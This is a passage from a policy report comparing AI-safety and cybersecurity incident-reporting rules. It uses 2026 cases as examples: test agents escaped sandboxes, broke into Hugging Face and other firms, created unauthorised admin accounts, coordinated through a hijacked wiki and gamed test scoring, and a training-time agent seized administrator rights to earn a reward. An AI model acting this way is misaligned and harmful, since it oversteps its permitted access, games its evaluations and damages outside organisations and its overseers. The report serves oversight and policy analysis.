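|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May (approximate) | Agents were on the internet | 10 June | 29 May |
| 27 June | Agents were probing the research network and using a message board | 12 July | 30 June |
| 5 July | The failed server had an unauthorised administrator account | 20 July | 8 July |
| 20 July | Agents had broken into Hugging Face | 4 August | 23 July |

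The earliest California deadline is 10 June and the latest is 4 August, 55 days later. A report filed on the earlier date would have reached the state a month before agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers, while one filed on the later date would have arrived two weeks after OpenAI told the public.

The argument for 20 July is that nobody can discover an intrusion before it happens. In late May, staff had seen agents where they should not have been, but nobody had yet broken into Hugging Face's internal systems. If a company had to report every such observation as a potential catastrophe, it would file many useless reports.

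The case for an earlier date depends on what counts as the incident. The deception category concerns a model that subverts its developer's controls and does not require an attack on anyone else. If the incident was the escape from the sandbox, the theft from Hugging Face was only a consequence, and OpenAI's staff had seen signs of an escape in May. On this view, 27 June is a stronger candidate than 26 May, because by then responders could see both the communication and the attempts to reach other machines.

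New York and Illinois have partly solved this problem. In both states, the reporting period can start when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company gains no time by delaying its legal analysis. New York's law also refers to the developer determining that one has occurred. The period presumably starts at whichever comes first, because otherwise the reference to facts would have no effect.

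It is still unclear whose knowledge starts the reporting period. The people who led OpenAI's response on 5 July did not know about the message board that colleagues had seen weeks before. If a company is treated as discovering something only when its managers understand it, poor internal communication gives the company more time to report. A stricter rule could start the period when any employee responsible for safety or security learns the relevant facts. This would be demanding for a company with thousands of staff, but it would give managers a reason to make sure they hear about such observations.

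### The European duty

The EU AI Act requires incident reports from providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Under Article 55, they must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Where appropriate, they must also inform national authorities. The Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. It published a standard reporting form in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

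The Act does not say how many days "undue delay" means. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, sets deadlines for the first report. They run from the moment a company becomes aware that its model was involved:

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
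| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The Hugging Face intrusion fits this scheme much better than the American one. Agents gained administrator-level access and downloaded private code, which is a serious cybersecurity breach on any ordinary understanding, and reporting it doesn't require anyone to prove deception or estimate the risk of a catastrophe. The start of the reporting period is also clearer, because OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July. The first report would have been due on 25 July, ten days before the latest California deadline.

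Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that other lawyers contest the Act's reach. One likely difficulty is that the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. OpenAI's agents ran on two models, and Arnold and Llerena describe only the more powerful one as unreleased. If the other was already on the market, the exemption would cover less of the incident. It would be harder to apply the Act to an intrusion by unreleased models alone, even though such models may be the most dangerous a company has.

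The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, eight days after the five-day deadline would have passed. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). These fines could be far larger than the American ones. A company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The Next Web reported that the unit responsible had only 36 people when the powers took effect.

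The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, disclosed that the office had sent requests covering security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. They went to OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion and to Anthropic over a model that had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting, adds that both companies had volunteered documents, which the office found insufficient.

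OpenAI's other European filings suggest that the threshold is unsettled in practice too. The company filed an incident report about the German wiki that its agents had used as a message board, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission would not say when it received the report, so it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI reported the spring events without undue delay. When a Commission spokesperson spoke to Euractiv, OpenAI had not filed a formal report about another security incident, known as "RubyGems", though the AI Office knew of it and was in touch with the company. The law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

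### Proposals to change the reporting rules

Arnold and Llerena want the duty to report an event to depend on how much officials would learn from it about the risks. Developers would report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Theft of a model or loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. Deception would still be enough to trigger a report, but events without it could also qualify. They argue that this broader duty is reasonable as long as the reports stay short, and that the present narrow categories would suit more burdensome disclosures.

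The main difficulty is the number of possible reports. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. If developers had to report every surprising act by an agent, they would either overwhelm a small state office or decide for themselves what was surprising enough. Arnold and Llerena would therefore let an agency write detailed rules and remove types of events from the reporting requirement once they are well understood.

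New York's new office can already make rules to implement the state's law and may consider further reporting requirements, including on information that emerges after a critical safety incident. California's law is less flexible. Although a spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolve, the law's yearly review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Legislators would have to amend the definition of a critical safety incident themselves.

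Another proposal is to extend reporting on unreleased models. SB 53 already applies to them in principle, because a model can be a frontier model before anyone outside the company uses it. Incidents involving these models fall outside the law mainly because its incident categories are so narrow. New York and Illinois have also copied California's requirement for regular summaries of risk assessments on internal use. But Arnold and Llerena warn that if a law requires summaries without setting a minimum standard for assessments, a company has a reason to assess less rigorously or not at all. SB 53 partly guards against this, because large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess internal use and can be fined for not following it.

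Arnold and Llerena would also split reporting into two stages when a full report would interfere with stopping an attack. The developer would first send a simple notice, then provide the details after resolving the incident or when officials asked for them. The European code already works roughly this way. California requires a brief notice but makes any later report optional.

Those details would have mattered in July. Arnold and Llerena list questions that OpenAI's initial disclosure left open, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long detection took, whether there had been earlier warning signs, and what safeguards would apply when testing restarted. OpenAI voluntarily answered many of these questions in August. A company that discloses less can avoid the criticism that followed, which is one of the better arguments for requiring such answers.

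State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has defended it as a compromise that Newsom would sign. Wiener believes that SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits, which might have uncovered weaknesses in OpenAI's testing before July, though an auditor might not have found the message board.

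### OpenAI's request to California

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had not supported until after Newsom signed it. The proposal, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, would require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, defined as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Developers would also have to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

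This definition would clearly cover the Hugging Face intrusion, without anyone having to show injury, deception or catastrophic risk. It would probably not cover the notes that agents left on OpenAI's own server in May, or the use of the German wiki unless confidential information was at stake, so it would miss some of the early signals that could have prevented the July attack. The request, as described, is also more about monitoring than reporting. Unless legislators also changed the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect a break-in under the new rule and still have no duty to tell the state.

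Critics saw a commercial motive in OpenAI's request for more regulation. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, said the extra staff, technology and internal reviews could form a "moat" protecting established companies from newer ones (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI has acknowledged that its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A year earlier, it had warned Newsom that early-stage companies often cannot absorb compliance costs that large ones can.

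The charge has some merit, because OpenAI had already begun paying for the monitoring it wanted others to adopt. But SB 53 covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and few start-ups do. The burden would fall mainly on OpenAI's large rivals unless California later lowered the thresholds. Kimura also accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they helped OpenAI. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI teased OpenAI about its earlier attitude to SB 53 but welcomed its acknowledgement that a model can be dangerous before release.

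The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called SB 53 a critical first step but said California would still need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It listed sorting incident reports by urgency among the design choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

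## Which reports general cybersecurity laws require

General cybersecurity laws apply whether or not an AI model was involved in an intrusion. They require the breached organisation or the owner of the stolen data to report it. The model's developer rarely has to report unless the model also harmed the developer's own systems.

In the United States, one federal law covers critical infrastructure and a securities rule covers publicly traded companies. Neither applied to the Hugging Face intrusion, because the law was not yet in force and Hugging Face and OpenAI were not publicly traded.

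### Critical infrastructure: CIRCIA

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. It will require covered organisations to tell CISA about a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. These requirements don't apply until CISA's final rule takes effect, according to CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA)*.

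CISA missed a statutory deadline for that rule in October 2025 and a later target of May 2026. It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and the review was still pending on 10 November, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Major federal rules normally take effect at least 60 days after publication, so the reporting duty is unlikely to apply before 2027. The draft is not public, and the law firm Wiley, in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, considers it unclear how much CISA has changed since its April 2024 proposal.

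CISA's proposed rule would cover organisations in 16 sectors that exceed the federal size limits for a small business, and some organisations of any size, including certain hospitals, communications providers and defence contractors. An industry expert put the total at about 316,000, according to Poireault's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026). Information technology is one of the 16 sectors, so a large AI developer would probably be covered. But the duty applies to businesses that are "victims of cyberattacks" (Congressional Research Service, *CIRCIA*, 2024), so a developer would have to report damage to its own systems but not damage its model caused elsewhere.

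Under the proposal, an incident is reportable if it causes a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the organisation's systems, seriously affects their safety, or disrupts its business. Unauthorised access through a compromised supplier also counts. The reports are not public, and the law exempts them from freedom-of-information requests and bars their use as evidence in enforcement. Poireault notes that these protections don't cover the underlying incident or answers that CISA obtains by subpoena. Organisations would have to keep logs and other records for two years.

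### Listed companies: Form 8-K

A company with shares on an American exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must make this decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident.

The form goes to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes it online. The company describes the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business. It can leave out technical details that would hinder its response. The US Attorney General can delay publication if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

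Banking and securities groups want the SEC to abolish this Form 8-K requirement. Their request, listed on the SEC's website as *Joint Petition for Rulemaking*, also covers Form 6-K, the equivalent for foreign companies. Opponents of the requirement argue that publicity during an attack helps the attackers and interferes with confidential reports to the authorities. But Form 8-K is the only early report discussed here that other potential victims can read.

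### Personal data: state laws and health records

Every American state has a breach-notification law. These laws apply when someone obtains certain kinds of unencrypted personal information, such as a name with a Social Security number. Many states also cover medical information. The owner of the data must tell the people affected. In most states, the owner must also tell the attorney general or another agency if enough residents are affected. A company that only stores the data must tell the owner.

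Deadlines for reporting data breaches vary by state. Since January 2026, California has given businesses 30 days from discovering a breach to notify affected residents. If more than 500 residents are affected, the business must also send the attorney general a sample notice within 15 days of notifying them. Texas allows 60 days to notify residents, but breaches affecting at least 250 Texans must also be reported to the attorney general within 30 days. Both attorneys general publish information about the breaches reported to them.

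HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, also requires notices when patient records are breached. A supplier that handles records for a hospital has up to 60 days to tell the hospital, which then has up to 60 days to tell patients. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital must tell the Department of Health and Human Services within the same 60 days, and the department lists the breach on a public website. Larger breaches also require a notice to local media.

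Under HIPAA, an organisation discovers a breach on the first day that any member of its workforce knows of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. This largely settles whose knowledge counts as discovery, a question California's AI law leaves open.

All these laws apply only to certain types of data. An intruder who takes only source code and technical credentials may trigger none of them, however skilled the intrusion. Most of the data known to have left Hugging Face was of this kind.

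### European notices: NIS2 and GDPR

The NIS2 Directive is the EU's general cybersecurity law for important sectors, including health, energy and the manufacture of medical devices. It applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations, which must report any incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption, serious financial loss or considerable damage to other people. They send the national cybersecurity authority or response team three reports: an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report one month after that notification. Authorities don't normally publish the reports, but they can inform the public when necessary.

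The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any breach of personal data, a much broader category than most American state laws cover. The organisation that decides how the data is used, called the controller, must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected without undue delay. A supplier that only processes data for the controller must notify the controller without undue delay. Notices to the authority are not routinely public.

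### A worked example

A hypothetical company sells infusion pumps and runs the software that monitors them for hospitals in Texas and Belgium. Its shares trade in New York, and its Belgian subsidiary is large enough for NIS2 to apply.

- **Saturday 27 February 2027:** During a test, an AI company's model escapes its sandbox, breaks into the supplier's network and copies the records of 20,000 patients in Texas and 5,000 in Belgium.
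- **Tuesday 2 March:** The supplier discovers the theft and tells the hospitals the same day.
- **Monday 8 March:** The supplier decides that the incident is material.
- **Wednesday 10 March:** The AI company discovers what its model did and tells the supplier.

The table assumes that CISA's final rule is in force and matches the 2024 proposal. It leaves out the AI safety laws described in section 3.

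| Deadline (2027) | Who reports | Recipient | Law | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptly after 2 March | Supplier | Hospitals | GDPR, Texas law and HIPAA | No |
| 3 March | Supplier's Belgian subsidiary | Belgium's cybersecurity centre | NIS2, early warning | No |
| 5 March | Supplier's Belgian subsidiary | Belgium's cybersecurity centre | NIS2, notification | No |
| 5 March | Supplier | CISA | CIRCIA | No |
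| 5 March | Belgian hospitals | Belgium's data protection authority | GDPR | No |
| Without undue delay | Belgian hospitals | Patients, if the risk to them is high | GDPR | Not usually |
| 12 March | Supplier | SEC | Form 8-K | Yes |
| 1 April | Texas hospitals | Texas attorney general | Texas law | Yes, in summary |
| 5 April | Supplier's Belgian subsidiary | Belgium's cybersecurity centre | NIS2, final report | No |
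| 1 May | Texas hospitals | Patients, health department and local media | HIPAA and Texas law | Yes |
| No deadline | AI company | Supplier | No general duty | No |
| 13 March, if the escape substantially harmed its own systems | AI company | CISA | CIRCIA | No |
| Four business days after deciding that harm to its own systems is material | AI company, if listed | SEC | Form 8-K | Yes |
| Probably none | AI company | Patients and data protection authorities | State laws and GDPR | Not applicable |

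The last row is uncertain. The AI company does not own the records, but it may have copies on its servers after the test. If its agents put these copies on a public website, as happened with some of Hugging Face's private data, a European authority might treat this as a second breach for which the AI company was responsible. The hospitals' notices might not cover this second breach.

The supplier and its subsidiary must make five filings with three authorities and warn the hospitals. The AI company may not have to file anything, even though its test caused the intrusion.

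### What these reports leave out

The first four reports to authorities in the example are due by 5 March, five days before the supplier learns that a model was responsible. They will probably describe an unknown hacker. The supplier can correct them later, because NIS2 requires a final report and CIRCIA requires organisations to update CISA when they learn substantial new information. But if the AI company never comes forward, the supplier may never learn that a model was responsible.

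None of these laws expressly requires victims to report whether the intruder used an AI model, or which one, though other required information could reveal this. A final report under NIS2 must give the type of threat or the likely root cause, and a CIRCIA report must identify anyone the victim reasonably believes to be responsible. Officials could identify an AI-enabled incident from this information only if the victim had recognised the use of AI and thought it worth mentioning.

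CISA could have asked directly about AI when it revised its voluntary reporting form on 9 November 2026. According to Mascellino, the new form asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider. It also uses MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, for questions about what the victim observed. An intrusion by an AI agent would fit under hacking techniques, alongside intrusions by people. The catalogue has an entry for obtaining AI tools, but attackers do this before the break-in, when a victim is unlikely to see it.

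The developer's logs are even less likely to reach an agency. Attackers who misuse a model may never break into the developer's own network, in which case the developer has no breach to report. None of the laws in this section would have required Anthropic to report the 2025 espionage campaign merely because the hackers used Claude Code. CISA's subpoena power under CIRCIA would not help much either, since it applies to covered organisations that have failed to report their own incidents.

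Developers can share information voluntarily, and a 2015 federal law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack. Infrastructure associations have asked Congress to renew that law for ten years because of AI threats (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). Renewal would remove one reason for developers to withhold information but would not require them to share it.

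### New questions on old forms, or a separate channel

The simplest remedy would be to add questions to the existing forms asking whether the victim suspects that an AI model was used, which model, and on what evidence. Victims will be filing these reports anyway, and CISA expected more than 200,000 of them by 2033 under its proposed rule, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2024). Even incomplete answers from so many victims could show whether AI-enabled intrusions were becoming more common and which sectors they affected. The answers would also cover attacks that use open-weight models, for which no developer has logs.

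The main objection is that victims would often have to guess. Even Hugging Face, with its in-house knowledge of AI, guessed wrong, and a hospital supplier would probably do worse. Statistics from a form that allowed only "yes" or "no" could be worse than none, so the form would need an "unknown" option. It would also need to ask about things the victim can observe, such as the speed of the commands or an AI provider's account details left on a machine. CISA could ask again when the victim updates its report.

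A separate channel would take reports from developers, whose logs usually show which model acted and on whose instructions. Developers can also report events with no outside victim, such as the notes that OpenAI's agents left in May. State AI laws already provide such a channel, but few incidents are serious enough to qualify.

A reporting requirement with a high threshold can produce very few reports for years. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* cites figures showing that the body that sets reliability standards for the American power grid received 16 cybersecurity reports in the first four years of one of its reporting standards. None described an incident that met the standard's main definition. The paper also says power companies can submit the same reports on an Energy Department form, so one form can serve two sets of rules.

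Businesses already complain about duplicate reports. In July 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations from 37 agencies. That month it also heard from six industry representatives from large trade groups. According to Ampyx Cyber, a few from the financial sector described reporting the same incident to a credit union regulator within 72 hours, to CISA within 24 to 72 hours under the proposed rule, and to the SEC within four business days, with a different definition each time. Six people are a small sample, but the deadlines they described are easy to check.

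This burden is heaviest for small firms, where the same person may have to fill in the forms and get the intruder out. CIRCIA's size limits would exempt many of them, but firms in some categories would have to report regardless of size. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cost more than $2.6 billion in total by 2033, or about $13,000 per expected report. Much of that would cover government costs and the time companies spend learning the rules, so writing a single report should cost far less. Two or three extra questions would add little to that cost, but a separate AI report would give the victim another deadline to meet, another definition to apply and possibly another lawyer to pay.

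Using both methods and dividing the work would probably be better. The victim would answer the short questions on a form it already has to file, and the developer would send its logs and technical explanation separately. Officials would need a shared case number to avoid counting the incident twice. According to CISA's 2024 launch announcement, its portal lets users share submitted reports with colleagues or clients, so linking two companies' reports should be feasible.

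Governments are already trying to reduce duplication in incident reporting, so adding questions about AI now would save agencies from having to reopen the forms later. Once CIRCIA's rule takes effect, federal agencies will have to pass incident reports to CISA within 24 hours, and CISA will have to make them available to other appropriate agencies just as quickly. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that organisations file NIS2, GDPR and several other notices through a single portal. It also proposed limiting GDPR notices to high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours.

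### When the developer is a listed company

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, as Euronews reported in *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The company is now subject to the Form 8-K rule, as some of its rivals, including Meta, have been for years. A foreign developer with shares in the United States would usually make similar disclosures on Form 6-K, as SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) explains.

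A publicly listed developer does not have to disclose every autonomous incident in a public filing. The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence "on or conducted through" the company's information systems that endangers those systems or the information in them. An intrusion into another company may begin on the developer's systems without endangering them. If OpenAI had been listed in July 2026, its agents' unauthorised administrator accounts and reading of stored secrets would have met the definition. The Hugging Face intrusion alone would have been harder to fit within it.

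The incident must also be material to the developer's investors. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so the cost of cleaning up a small victim's network would hardly affect its finances. But companies must also consider reputational harm, lost customers and the likelihood of lawsuits or investigations. An incident that costs little to clean up could therefore be material if it led a regulator to delay an important model.

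Even then, the developer may tell the public before the deadline. If OpenAI had been a listed company and had decided on 20 July that the incident was material, its form would have been due on 24 July, three days after its actual announcement. The rule would matter more for a developer that preferred not to disclose an incident.

Publicly traded developers must also describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity risks and who oversees them. Investors can sue over misleading statements, which gives a developer a reason to be accurate but may make its lawyers cautious about publishing early findings.

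An AI company that sells to the government may also have to report incidents under its contracts, whether or not it is publicly listed. Defence contractors already have to report cyber incidents to the Pentagon. Rules nearing completion in October would require federal contractors that handle certain sensitive information to report breaches within 72 hours, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026).

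## Publishing an account and letting outsiders check it

None of the reporting laws described so far requires an AI developer to publish a full account of an intrusion, so developers largely choose what to tell the public and when. Anthropic spent about two months on its report on the 2025 espionage campaign and published it as a finished document. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion within a day, then corrected and extended its account over the next five weeks. Both companies drew complaints about what they had left out.

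### The report on the 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The letter from Senator Hassan's office lists technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets. In one case, the hackers got Claude to map a victim's internal network and pick out its most valuable systems, including databases.

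Most of the attacks failed. Anthropic wrote that the hackers had broken into a small number of the roughly 30 organisations but did not give a figure, so outsiders cannot calculate the success rate. The widely quoted figure that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work is a measure of how much labour the hackers saved, not how well the attacks worked. People still chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work.

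Some security researchers doubted the account. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group asked why attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as server addresses, file fingerprints and account names that other organisations can look for in their own logs.

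Beaumont also thought existing defences would probably catch the hackers' tools, which were mostly ordinary open-source software. If so, the missing indicators did defenders little harm. The omission was a bigger problem for outsiders trying to check Anthropic's claims, because they could not match the campaign to attacks they had seen elsewhere. Anthropic may have had a good reason to hold the indicators back at first, since attackers can learn from a published address which of their servers investigators have found. That reason becomes weaker once the attackers have stopped using those servers.

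### OpenAI's account in instalments

OpenAI disclosed the most embarrassing facts at once. In its post of 21 July, OpenAI admitted both the break-in and the missing classifiers. Other parts of the post needed correcting or completing:

| Subject | Post of 21 July | Later account |
|---|---|---|
| The more capable model | A "pre-release" model | A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release (OpenAI, 28 July) |
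| How the agents worked | No mention of communication between them | They used a shared message board (OpenAI's Black Hat talk, 5 August) |
| Detection | OpenAI's security team found the activity | Staff had seen some signs in late May, and the July alert did not point to Hugging Face (OpenAI, 26 August) |
| Motive | To obtain the test's solutions | Mainly to learn how the test was scored (METR, 26 August) |

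The correction about the model was reassuring for customers, who might otherwise have expected to use it soon. On 28 July OpenAI added that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. But a month later it disclosed that a model from the same family as Astra, its next release, had attacked OpenAI's own servers on 19 July. The model that attacked the servers was a separate version with different training, and OpenAI did not intend to release it. The July statement was accurate, but it covered only the attack on Hugging Face.

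OpenAI placed its updates of 28 and 29 July above the original text and dated them. The second announced that the security company CrowdStrike, METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research were helping to examine the incident, and made no corrections. Dated updates are better than silent editing because readers can see what changed. However, OpenAI left the old wording unmarked, so anyone who skipped the updates would still read about a "pre-release" model.

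The technical report of 26 August is more useful on causes. OpenAI blamed a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": tasks that may have had no solution, models that rarely gave up, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their assignments. It also searched its training records for the origins of this behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to set the time of a post on a mock social media site through an interface that had no such function. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. Training had therefore encouraged part of the behaviour, which makes "rare and unexpected" less convincing.

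OpenAI also tested whether its products would behave the same way. In preliminary experiments, models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. Customers will want to know this, but OpenAI designed the test itself and already knew which behaviour to look for.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report left out the prompt the company gave the agents. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment on the omission. The report also contained no code and left out the more alarming agent messages that OpenAI staff had shown at Black Hat. Hugging Face's post-mortem did include code, along with evidence from its own systems.

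METR supplied some of the missing information on the same day. It reported that each agent was instructed to use one particular software flaw and warned that other methods would fail. METR could not supply the reasoning of OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI did not explain why its on-call responders advised on 27 June that there was no need to stop the test. Another company would need that explanation to avoid the same mistake.

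### Similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's quick admission also helped victims of another company's model. It prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. The search found three intrusions, the earliest in April, which Anthropic described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic managed to reach two of the three affected organisations before publishing. Neither had noticed anything, so they might never have found out without OpenAI's post.

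In all three cases, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden data. Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the testing company that hosted the exercises. In the most serious case, the fictional company shared its name with a real one, and Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of the real company's data. In another, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it.

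Anthropic's July post gave dates for each step of its response and explained what the prompt had told Claude. Its explanation of the cause changed within a month. In July, the company considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay mainly with the test setup. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, also blamed the models, saying they had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

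By then Anthropic was also considering an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, so an accidental connection could not explain what the model did. *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (Willison, 2026) quotes the institute's finding that the agent created a second account to endorse its own malicious code.

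Meta disclosed much less. On 5 August it said that a mistake by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) includes a reply from Irregular, which said this was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed and denied that the model had escaped a sandbox. But Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cited unnamed sources who said the model had also changed the victim's internal systems. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) relied on press reports to explain what Meta had been testing.

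According to Willison, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May. Google knew by July but disclosed nothing until September, when it confirmed the intrusions after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Google said public disclosure was unnecessary because the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it determined that the company was real.

Google's reason is partly convincing, because readers might overlook serious mistakes if every contained one needed a long public report. But other developers also used Irregular's tests, and a short notice in July could have prompted them to check their own. One of Anthropic's three models had also stopped once it decided its target was real, and Anthropic still published that case.

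| Incident | Developer learned of its model's role | First public account | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign (Anthropic) | Mid-September 2025 | November 2025 | About 2 months |
| Hugging Face intrusion (OpenAI) | 20 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 1 day |
| Three test incidents (Anthropic) | 24 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | 6 days |
| Three test incidents (Google) | By July 2026 | 18 September 2026 | At least 7 weeks |

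### What an account should contain

Security teams at other organisations need indicators they can search for. Addresses and file fingerprints go out of date quickly, so descriptions of how an agent behaves may be more useful. OpenAI described how its agents passed requests through screenshot services, websites for sharing text and a stranger's cloud application. A defender can look for that pattern even if the next attacker uses different servers. Some indicators are more useful when shared privately, and Anthropic gave the indicators from its malicious package directly to the PyPI team.

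A timeline mainly serves victims, regulators and legislators, who want to know whether the developer could have warned them sooner. It should therefore start with the first sign anyone at the company saw. If OpenAI had started its timeline with the alert of 19 July, its response would have looked fast. The timeline should also include the dates on which the developer told victims and authorities. After Anthropic published its 2025 report, two senators still had to ask when the government had heard about the campaign.

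Customers want to know whether the product they use could do the same thing. For them, the company should identify the model, list which guardrails were on or off, and state whether outsiders have access to the model. Other developers need the prompt, the test setup and the causes so they can look for the same faults.

The account should also describe the effects on third parties, including those the developer doesn't name. Withholding a victim's name gives the victim time to make repairs, but its customers may need to change their passwords. The developer can at least state how many organisations were affected, what kind of service each provides and whether it has reached them. Unnamed victims may be identified anyway. In October, Anthropic published an account of its agents' activity without naming the websites involved. According to Willison, The New York Times then reported that the agents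 had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form.

A company can usually publish quickly without guessing. The early statements that lasted were about what had happened, which company was responsible and which guardrails were off, while those that changed were mostly about motives and causes, which take longer to investigate. A first post could stick to the established facts and list what the company doesn't know yet. In its first post, OpenAI called its findings preliminary but still asserted that "all evidence" pointed to models fixated on finding a solution to the test.

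Once a patch is out, there is no longer a reason to keep the software flaw secret. Companies may still want to withhold the agents' prompts and messages, which would help rivals more than hackers. They often treat such material as intellectual property, but outsiders need it to judge why a model behaved as it did. One option is to show it to assessors under agreed terms.

### What METR and Redwood Research could see

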